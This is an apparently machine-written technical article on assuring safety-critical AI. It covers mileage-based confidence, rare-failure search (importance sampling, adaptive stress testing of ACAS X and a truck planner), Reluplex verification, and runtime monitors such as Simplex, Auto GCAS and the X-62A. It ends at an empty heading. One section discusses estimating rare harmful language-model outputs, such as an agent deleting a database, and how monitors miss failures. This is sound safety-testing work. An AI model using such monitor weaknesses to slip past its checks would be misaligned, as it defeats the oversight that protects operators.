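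The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the floor. Raising the floor a thousandfold, to one death in a trillion miles, would cut the 79 billion miles to about 45 billion. An assessor who expects some deaths should therefore justify the floor as carefully as the prior confidence.

By the same method, a company that had reached 95% confidence after 69 million miles and then had a fatal crash would need about 1.5 billion more miles to regain that confidence, assuming it changed nothing. If it redesigns the car, as it probably should, the earlier data may become obsolete, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

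### What could justify 90% confidence

A learned component alone probably cannot justify 90% confidence in such a strict goal, because reviewers cannot check its design against written requirements. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying instead on a separate safety subsystem that has a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, and contains no machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. They can then estimate what share of similar subsystems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults after long service. That share, reduced somewhat because the records may be incomplete, is a reasonable starting value for the prior confidence. Clean results in simulation could raise it.

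This approach is sensible for a car that can stop, but less convincing for an aircraft, which has no equally simple safe state, or for a tool that advises on traffic across a country. Even in a car, the subsystem has to detect the danger before it can brake, and it may depend on the same cameras that misled the learned component. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous cars.

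A manufacturer's optimism can also enter the calculation through the prior. Boeing's severity rating for MCAS depended on an untested belief about how quickly pilots would react, and a prior of 90% could depend on an equally untested belief about a safety subsystem. A regulator could guard against this by asking for the result at several levels of prior confidence. If the safety case succeeds at 90% but fails at 70%, the regulator should examine the evidence for the 90% before counting any miles driven as support.

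The method is easier to use when the target is modest. Suppose a farm or factory vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles. An assessor who is 90% sure that the vehicle is ten times better than that needs fewer than 1,000 miles of testing without a failure.

### Updates and new conditions

All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change and that its operating conditions stay statistically the same. These assumptions fail whenever developers release an update, or when operators expand to a new city or go through their first winter.

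Zhao and colleagues extended their method to these cases by adding one more belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all those miles count toward the new version and it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

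In that last result, the company seems worse off for having the old record because the assessor had strong evidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. If the developer can gather fresh evidence that the new version meets the goal, it could start again at 69 million. A developer who wants to keep counting old miles therefore has to show that an update did no harm, which is difficult after retraining.

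A record of steady improvement does not show that a system is safe now, because the latest update may have made it worse. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system.

Developers also report how rarely a safety driver has to take over from the car, which Zhao and colleagues argue is a poor guide to safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, they are likely to trust it more and watch it less, so takeovers can become rarer partly because supervision has got worse.

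Test results can also stop applying when conditions change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that test inputs have to match the mix the system will meet in use. If a routing tool has run for 10,000 hours in calm weather, those hours provide little evidence of how it will perform in thunderstorms. Averaging results across both kinds of weather would hide this, so testers should count hours separately for each condition that might change how the system behaves.

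### Records that leave out the type of failure

Even a large and representative record can mislead if it lacks detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre an autonomous car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Many logs would record that a failure occurred but not which type.

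In their example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit. As long as the monitor never fails, the level of detail in the log makes no difference. The results separate after a single failure. Take a monitor that had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed:

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed to regain 95% confidence |
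|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | Roughly 10 billion |
| The type, and a lowest plausible rate for each type | About 10 trillion |
| The type, but a lowest plausible rate only for both types combined | No number is enough |

The assessor with the vaguest log is the easiest to reassure, although a vaguer log should make an assessor harder to reassure. Suppose the monitor misses a danger. An assessor in the last row has no evidence against the idea that a good monitor never makes this type of mistake. If that were true, one missed danger would prove that this monitor is not a good one, and no later success could change that. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure can't draw that inference, so the failure looks less serious to them.

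The last row assumes a degree of scepticism that few real assessors would share, and Salako and Muhammad call their targets illustrative. They did not link the monitor's failure rate to accidents. The result is a good reason to record the type of every failure and to collect evidence on how rare each type can be, but not to scrap a monitor. If the types are already lost, Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can still be conservative by calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

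Keeping good records is also harder than it sounds. When a monitor brakes and no accident follows, nobody sees what would have happened without the braking. Someone has to reconstruct it from the data logged beforehand, and the accuracy of the reconstruction is limited by the model used to produce it.

### Failures that are not independent

The test-length formula treats each hour or mile as an independent trial, but in real driving, easy conditions can last a long time. Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. As the monitor keeps working, the assessor's confidence in it rises at first, then falls, eventually approaching zero. After a very long run without failures, the most sceptical explanation is that conditions stayed easy throughout, and more testing in the same conditions cannot rule that out. Few assessors would follow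 the calculation that far, but it is still sound to conclude that a tester gains more by varying the conditions than by adding hours in familiar ones.

Independence also matters when engineers use two systems to back each other up. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same case only once in 100 million. This greatly reduces the testing, because each system only has to meet the 1-in-10,000 target. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that testing a car's camera system directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Using two independent neural networks would cut that to 52 million images.

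But if each network fails with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is roughly ρp + p². In the one-in-10,000 example, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures about 100 times more common. In the camera example, it raises the number of images needed back to about 37 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations. Two networks that recognise handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when trained on the same images and 0.58 when trained on different ones. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. These were small academic tasks, and a camera paired with radar may have a lower correlation than two networks given the same picture. But a developer who wants to rely on that has to show that the correlation is low enough, which takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

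### What driverless mileage supports

Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. That much driving can be ample testing for one claim but provide almost no evidence for another.

Twenty million miles is far too short a distance to support a claim about deaths. Average human drivers would have about an 80% chance of covering it without killing anyone, and a car three times as deadly would have about an even chance. Driving that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car was less than 14 times as deadly as a human driver. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show from road evidence alone that it is as safe as human drivers, and about 27.5 billion to show that it is 100 times safer.

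Injuries are a more promising measure than deaths because they are much more common. The German figures that Gottschalk and colleagues use imply about 127 injuries for every death. At the German rate, human drivers would injure about 16 people over 20 million miles, so nine or fewer injuries over the same distance would be good statistical evidence that a fleet injures people less often than human drivers do. The comparison would be fair only if the human figures came from the same kinds of streets and injuries were counted in the same way.

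Fewer injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths. A car could avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed, which would barely change the injury count. The injury record is some evidence that the car is not generally dangerous, so it could reasonably raise an assessor's prior confidence, but it cannot replace the missing evidence about deaths.

Mileage totals also mix different cars and circumstances. Regulators usually require a safety driver during testing, so those miles show how safe the car and driver are together. Developers also update the software, and one city's streets may be much easier than another's. Before using a published total, an assessor should ask how many of the miles the current version drove without a safety driver, in conditions like those it will face next. Operators can still use early miles to decide how far to expand,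 since a small fleet exposes few people to risk while the evidence builds.

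## Searching for rare failures before deployment

Testing a claim that a system fails dangerously only once per billion hours takes billions of hours of ordinary operation, most of them uneventful. In a simulator, engineers can choose the conditions and search for rare combinations of weather, traffic and sensor error that might cause the system to fail, instead of waiting for them to occur.

Engineers may want to find a failure so that they can fix it (falsification), estimate how probable failure is, or prove that a whole class of failures cannot occur (formal verification). The results of these methods are easy to confuse. A search algorithm may cause a crash in most of its runs even though the system would almost never crash in service. And if a search finds no failures, the system may still have some.

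### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest approach, called Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw the wind, traffic and sensor errors at random, as often as they would occur in service, and count the failures. If the system fails with probability P in each run, the typical relative error of the estimate after N runs follows from a formula in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025):

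relative error = √((1 − P) / (N × P))

For a relative error of 10%, N has to be about 100 divided by P. Suppose, for example, that a system fails whenever a gust is more than five standard deviations above average, and that gusts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The chance of failure is then about 2.9 in ten million per run, so the tester needs about 350 million runs. In a truck simulator described below, each run took about 47 seconds, so one machine would need more than 500 years to make the estimate and about five years, on average, to see a single failure.

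### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability density of condition x in service, and q(x) the density the tester uses instead. The estimate of the failure probability is:

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in failure and 0 otherwise, and the ratio p/q is the run's weight. If the tester samples some condition a million times more often than it occurs in service, each failure under that condition counts as a millionth of a failure. On average the estimate equals the true probability, as long as q gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

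In the gust example, the tester could draw from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead of 0. About half of the draws are then failures. A gust just above 5 has a weight of about 3.7 in a million, and a gust of 6 has a weight of about 2.5 in 100 million. The tester averages these weights over all draws, counting the harmless ones as zero, and gets an estimated failure probability of about 2.9 in ten million. The relative error falls to 10% after about 570 draws, roughly 600,000 times fewer than random simulation needs.

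The example is easy because the tester already knows where the failures are, whereas in a realistic problem the tester has to find them first. Kruse and colleagues simulated a diving F-16 fighter whose automatic ground-avoidance system relies on drifting sensors. Each run contains 202 random quantities, and the aircraft can fail by hitting the ground or by stalling, so the researchers sampled from a mixture of eight distributions and repeatedly refitted it to the runs that came closest to failure.

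If the sampling distribution misses one group of failures, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the system in the gust example also fails when a gust is more than five standard deviations below average. The true failure probability doubles, but a tester drawing from the distribution centred on 5 would see one of these failures only about once in 10²³ draws. The 570 draws would give an estimate of half the true probability, with an apparent error of 10%. The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, but only because of the enormous weight it gives to draws that no tester will see in practice.

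One protection is to take some of the draws from the conditions expected in service. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limits how large any weight can be. The paper uses that limit to derive an upper bound on the failure probability, which holds at a chosen confidence even if the search missed some failures. But at 95% confidence, the bound cannot fall below about 8.6 divided by the number of runs. To support a claim of one failure in a billion runs, a tester would therefore need at least about 8.6 billion runs, while the direct test from the previous section needs 3 billion without a failure. The method is useful for failures that are less rare. At one in a billion, importance sampling saves effort only if the tester assumes that the search missed nothing important.

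### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Testers can also reach a rare failure gradually. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, each contained in the one before. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

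P = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T

For a collision between aircraft, each step could be a smaller miss distance. The tester runs some random encounters, keeps the closest tenth, makes small changes to those and again keeps the closest tenth. Seven such steps reach an event with a probability of one in ten million. If all the runs were independent, estimating that probability with a 10% relative error would take about 6,300 runs per step, or 44,000 in total. Random simulation would need a billion. The real number for the stepwise method is higher than 44,000 because runs that start from variations of the same encounter are similar.

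This works only if near misses lead the search towards the real failures. For example, most close encounters might come from aircraft turning towards each other, while the collisions the system cannot prevent come from a coordination fault that looks harmless until late. The first step would then discard the encounters that lead to those collisions. Helal and Elvira warn that methods which adapt a single sampling distribution can settle on one type of failure and neglect others. Their method uses several distributions at once, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

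### Adaptive stress testing of a collision-avoidance system

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is perhaps 20 to 40 seconds away. The FAA was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. The search works like this:

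1. The simulator starts an encounter between aircraft. At each step, the search algorithm chooses the random seed that determines what the pilots do next.
2. The algorithm receives a score equal to the logarithm of that behaviour's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reflects how likely the whole sequence is.
3. If the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision, the algorithm receives no penalty for missing. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft stayed.
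4. The algorithm repeats this thousands of times, and spends more of its runs on the choices that have scored well.

The algorithm works without access to the system's internals, so it suited the ACAS X prototypes, which the FAA supplied as compiled programs.

A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so that pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft.

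The team chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the algorithm then searched for the worst continuation, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later prototype allowed a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters when it was run on about six million drawn at random from the same traffic model.

Searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters found near mid-air collisions in 25 of them. Some came from a design fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system then gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the fault and were working on it. Rediscovering it was still useful because it showed that the method can find faults of that kind.

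Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looked for encounters in which only one failed. They found 28 failure sequences for ACAS X alone and 39 for TCAS alone. A developer could compare two versions of an AI system in the same way. This kind of search can quickly show that an update did harm, but the algorithm may overlook a new failure, so finding none doesn't prove that the update was harmless.

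### Finding crashes in a commercial truck's software

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple academic driving software, which fails often enough to make the search easy. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests on a commercial self-driving truck's planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, supported the work and employs three of the nine authors.

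In the main scenario, a car cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. The simulator adds errors to the truck's estimate of where the car is, and the search looks for errors that cause a collision. The team compared random sampling with adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The last method uses a diffusion model, a type of generative AI that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case histories of sensor errors. The tester simulates a batch of random histories, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and trains the model on those. The model then generates a new batch, and the process repeats. Because the model learns a distribution of error histories, it can produce several kinds of failure.

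| Method | Training episodes | Test episodes | Test episodes ending in collision | Computing cost per collision in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | 2,000 | None | Not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | 2 cents |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | 52 cents |

Both search methods found crashes that random sampling missed, and they used fewer episodes even counting training. But the comparison leaves out earlier tuning of adaptive stress testing, in which the team tried 15 settings with 300 training episodes each.

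Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but they were much less likely to happen and closely resembled one another. It also added sensor errors that did not contribute to the crashes. The diffusion model found only nine collisions, but they were more varied, and its sensor errors were about as likely as those in random sampling. A developer with a long list of faults to fix would probably learn more from these nine than from hundreds of near copies. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car, and the team attributed the other five to the planner.

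A regulator cannot determine from any of these percentages how often the truck would crash. Of the three tests, only the random one supports a direct estimate. Since it produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the planner fails in fewer than about one in 670 such episodes.

Warner and colleagues then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce 300 failures to three typical patterns of sensor error. When they replayed the patterns, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. Engineers can now test a repair against these patterns, but a repair that prevents the crashes they cause could still leave other failures in place.

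### When the simulator leaves out the hazard

In the truck study, Warner and colleagues assumed that errors in measuring the car's position follow a normal distribution and grow with distance. They treat these errors as an upper limit set by a safety requirement, and argue that a sensor meeting it should do at least as well. That is reasonable for the size of the errors, but real sensors can fail in other ways. A camera might fail to detect the car, or a misaligned sensor might report it half a metre too far left for an entire trip. Warner and colleagues did not examine how well their simulated failures match real ones.

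When failures are rare, a small mistake in the assumed conditions can make the estimate badly wrong. In the gust example, if the real spread of gusts is 10% larger than the tester assumed, the chance of exceeding the limit is almost ten times higher than estimated. If it is 20% larger, the chance is more than 50 times higher. The tester could spend months reducing the sampling error from 10% to 1% without noticing either mistake. Testers should therefore repeat the estimate under several plausible assumptions and report the range of results.

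A hazard missing from the simulator is harder to deal with, because no setting of the simulator produces it and so no search algorithm can find it. Suppose a simulation correctly estimates one failure in a billion hours, but leaves out a sensor fault that occurs once in a million hours and causes an accident one time in 100. That fault alone causes one accident in 100 million hours, ten times the simulated rate.

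The ACAS X simulator had gaps of this kind. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots followed every instruction exactly, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones. A real pilot might react late or do the opposite. Other gaps made the system look worse than it was. The simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards another aircraft, so some of the failures it produced were even less likely in reality. Redesigning the system to prevent them might make it less safe, because earlier intervention would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

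Engineers can check whether some simulated failures also happen in reality by reproducing them on a test track or with real sensors in a laboratory. To learn about hazards the simulator leaves out, they need incident reports, recordings from live operation and people who know the work. For example, a controller who has seen a radar display freeze in a storm can suggest a test that an automated search could miss.

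### Proving that a failure cannot occur

Formal verification avoids missing failure regions because a proof covers every input in a stated range. The best-known example for neural networks concerns ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks, each with eight layers and 300 nodes. The networks took in the speeds, courses and positions of two aircraft and advised whether to turn. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks.

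Each node adds up its inputs and applies a rule called ReLU, which passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. In either case, the rest of the calculation is ordinary linear algebra. But 300 nodes with two cases each give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

Reluplex tests whether a neural network has a property by searching for a counterexample. To prove that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course, the engineer writes the network and the conditions for that failure as a set of equations and inequalities. The solver looks for a solution, at first letting nodes break the ReLU rule. It repairs them as it goes, and splits a node into its two cases only when it has to. Any solution it finds is an example of the failure, and if no solution exists, the property is true for every input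 in the range being checked.

Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the prototype always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that small changes to certain inputs do not change the advice. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could verify. But in the worst case, the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

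These proofs cover only the network's answer at one moment, so they don't show that two aircraft will avoid a collision. The network could correctly detect a conflict but advise a turn in the wrong direction. The aircraft could turn too slowly, or a sensor could give the network the wrong position, which could make its advice unsuitable even if it is correct for that input. Someone also has to define "close". A smaller concern is that the theory assumes exact arithmetic, while the solver rounds its numbers.

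Engineers can also prove only properties that they can write down. This limit is manageable for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are physical quantities such as speed and course, but not for a camera system that has to recognise runways. Engineers can prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular image leave the output unchanged, but fog and snow change the image too much for such a proof to apply.

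Researchers are trying to extend verification to larger and more varied networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. The paper doesn't establish how large a network current tools can handle. Dietrich and colleagues (2026) still describe verification methods as limited in the size and kind of real-world systems they can cover.

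Dietrich and colleagues suggest combining proof with sampling. Engineers first use a simplified model to prove which starting conditions are safe, then use importance sampling to estimate how often that conclusion fails in a more detailed simulator. In their example, a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared in the simplified model but at only 3 in the detailed one, so stopping from 30 metres per second takes 150 metres instead of 56. Engineers relying on a correct proof from the simplified model would have approved following distances that lead to a crash.

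### Rare outputs of language models

A language model has a source of failure that ACAS X lacks. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer many times and a dangerous one once. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how often a model will produce a particular rare output in response to a fixed prompt.

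They apply importance sampling to the model itself. They slightly change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) to make the rare output common, with a penalty that keeps the altered model close to the original. They then collect outputs from the altered model and correct for how much less likely the original was to produce each one. The correction is exact because the probability of every token is available from both models. For a fixed prompt, the tester therefore needs no simulator and avoids simulator error.

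Yang and colleagues tested 319 rare events, some with a probability of about one in a billion, on two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, their method typically needed about 1,100 outputs to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Random sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the computation needed to alter the model, the method used about 950 times less computation than random sampling. It was less efficient than random sampling for common events, using about 60 times as much computation when the event occurred about once in 390 outputs.

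Text makes the search harder. GPT-2 Small chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so even a ten-token output has around 10⁴⁷ possibilities. The corrections also multiply across tokens. If the altered model is wrong by a factor of 1.2 at each of 50 tokens, always in the same direction, the combined factor is about 9,000. Text also often has no equivalent of miss distance. An AI agent either deletes an important database or doesn't, and most harmless outputs don't show how close it came. Yang and colleagues suggest guiding the search with a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, while counting only actual deletions as failures.

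The altered model can also miss failures. If it learns one way of producing the event and neglects the others, the estimate will be too low, and the mistake won't be visible in the outputs it generates. Yang and colleagues could check their results because they chose events whose probabilities could be measured independently. They mostly tested for the appearance of particular words, but also tested a score for profanity. Nobody has a reliable reference value for the chance that an agent deletes a database, so it is less certain that the method would work as well for that kind of failure.

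A model used in operational control would also receive many different prompts, some written by attackers, and an estimate for one prompt does not cover the rest. To estimate the risk in service, the tester would need to know how often each kind of prompt occurs. This brings back the uncertainty about operating conditions that the exact correction had removed.

Testers can reduce the risk of a falsely low estimate by running several searches with different guides and planting a known fault to see whether each search finds it. If the estimates disagree, testers should investigate the highest one before averaging them. But an estimate covers only events someone has defined in advance, so an operator still needs runtime monitors for failures nobody thought to look for.

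## Limiting the harm when the system is wrong

A runtime monitor can limit the harm from failures that testing and searching have missed. It is a simpler, separately verified component that monitors the AI in operation and blocks or replaces unsafe commands. The AI then does not have to meet the whole safety target by itself, but the monitor must detect dangerous commands in time, and something trustworthy must take over.

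### An unproven controller with a verified fallback

In the Simplex architecture, an unproven controller, which may contain learned components, runs the system most of the time. A fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks what the unproven controller is about to do and switches to the fallback if necessary. The Boeing 777 has a similar design without machine learning. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how a complex controller flies the aircraft efficiently while a second one, derived from the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

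The standards organisation ASTM sets out how to use this approach on aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard offers it as an alternative to development assurance for functions that manufacturers cannot certify by the usual methods. Manufacturers still have to do assurance work, but on different parts. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that if the AI's function would have needed the highest assurance level, the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need that level. The manufacturer also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition in which the AI may operate. If either is missing for some range of speeds, for example, the manufacturer has to build it or keep the AI out of that range.

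This approach is particularly useful for learned components because they change often. Retraining can invalidate earlier tests of the AI, but it leaves any proof about the monitor intact. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification each time they change the main controller. It also warns that they still need some confidence in that controller, even with a monitor. An AI that produces more unsafe commands gives the monitor more chances to miss one.

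### One control cycle

Suppose an AI drives a delivery vehicle towards a parked lorry, and a monitor checks its commands ten times a second. Each cycle works like this:

1. Sensors report the vehicle's speed and its distance from the lorry. A simple check rejects readings that are missing or physically implausible.
2. The AI proposes a command, such as accelerating.
3. The monitor predicts where the vehicle will be a tenth of a second later if it carries out the command, and whether the fallback could still stop it from there.
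4. If the fallback could, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes control and brakes.
5. The fallback stays in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition for release, such as having stood still for two seconds.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs 40 metres to stop. If the AI first accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for one more cycle, the vehicle covers another 2 metres and then needs 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor must intervene at least 43.2 metres from the lorry. At 41 metres the vehicle could still stop if it braked at once, but if the monitor allows one more cycle of acceleration, the vehicle will hit the lorry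 at nearly 5 metres per second.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general rule for when the monitor should switch to the fallback. Engineers work out the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, then shrink it by the furthest the system could move in one cycle. The monitor switches as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

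The accuracy of these calculations depends on how accurately engineers know the fallback's performance. On a wet road where braking slows the vehicle at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, so a monitor set to switch at 43.2 metres would act too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the same point about Simplex designs in general. Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback's manoeuvre during operation. According to Hobbs and colleagues, advance calculation may greatly underestimate the safe region of a complicated system, which leads to needless interventions. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

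If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the danger passes, the AI may repeat the unsafe command, and control could switch back and forth several times a second. To prevent this, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the fallback in control long enough to stabilise the vehicle. Other designs avoid the abrupt switch by changing the AI's command only as much as safety requires, but this takes more computation.

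### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS was monitoring a human pilot, but the design is the same for monitoring an AI controller.

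Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. When the two meet, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then set Auto GCAS to act within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it themselves, switch the system off, or choose smaller safety margins for low flying. The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing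 collisions, and this ranking was critical in getting the system accepted.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because the pages were written at different times. The counts are good evidence that a monitor can save lives, but they leave out crashes it failed to prevent and times it pulled up needlessly. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in crashes where a working aircraft hits the ground, which would still leave one death in 50.

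Preventing ground collisions is also unusually well suited to a monitor because hills do not move, the map is available in advance, and pulling up is usually safe. The US Navy plans to install the system on two of its jet models, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 the US Air Force uses for research, has similar safeguards for learned controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that experiments must stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the F-16 can handle. If the aircraft crosses one of several safety limits, the system switches off the experimental controller and restores the F-16's ordinary handling. In the neural-network experiment the paper analyses, a safety pilot also watches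 the aircraft and can take control at any time.

The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, including dogfights between AI agents and a human-flown F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots on board monitored the aircraft and switched between agents, but never had to take over. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety limits let the team revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

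The flights show that a well-protected aircraft can make it practical to test unproven AI, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the agents are. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without a takeover would show, with 95% confidence, only that pilots need to take over on fewer than about 13% of flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries, both of which a combat aircraft would have to deal with.

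In September 2024 the X-62A flew with a different kind of protection, which blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system passed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Such attempts are useful for testing a monitor because they produce dangerous commands far more often than normal flying does. A human flew the aircraft, so the flights tested the monitor but not an AI.

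### When one fault defeats both parts

Suppose an AI issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, an unsafe command gets through once in 10 million hours, which is the tolerable rate for a hazardous failure on an airliner. Now suppose that 1% of the AI's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as ice on a sensor they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The monitor misses all of those commands and one in 1,000 of the rest:

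rate = 1/10,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 in a million hours

An unsafe command now gets through about once in 910,000 hours, eleven times as often as before. Catching more of the ordinary unsafe commands would hardly help. If the monitor missed only one in 10,000 of them, the rate would still be about one in 990,000 hours. Giving the monitor its own sensor would reduce the rate much more.

Common-cause failures are also hard to measure. To confirm that a monitor misses fewer than one ordinary unsafe command in 1,000, engineers can test it on about 3,000 simulated ones. But this test cannot measure what share of the AI's own failures also stop the monitor from detecting them. Collecting 3,000 natural failures, at one per 10,000 hours, would take 30 million hours, as long as a direct test for the hazardous limit. In practice, engineers have to base the case for independence mainly on the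 design, in which the AI and the monitor have separate sensors, computers and power supplies.

Shared parts can be easy to overlook. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the fallback removes the protection, even if engineers have proved both programs correct. Jackson and colleagues identify a more serious problem for self-driving cars, which is that Simplex guards against bad control decisions but usually relies on sensor data being interpreted correctly. If a vision network fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that gets its list of obstacles from the same network will not stop the car.

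### When the protection does the harm

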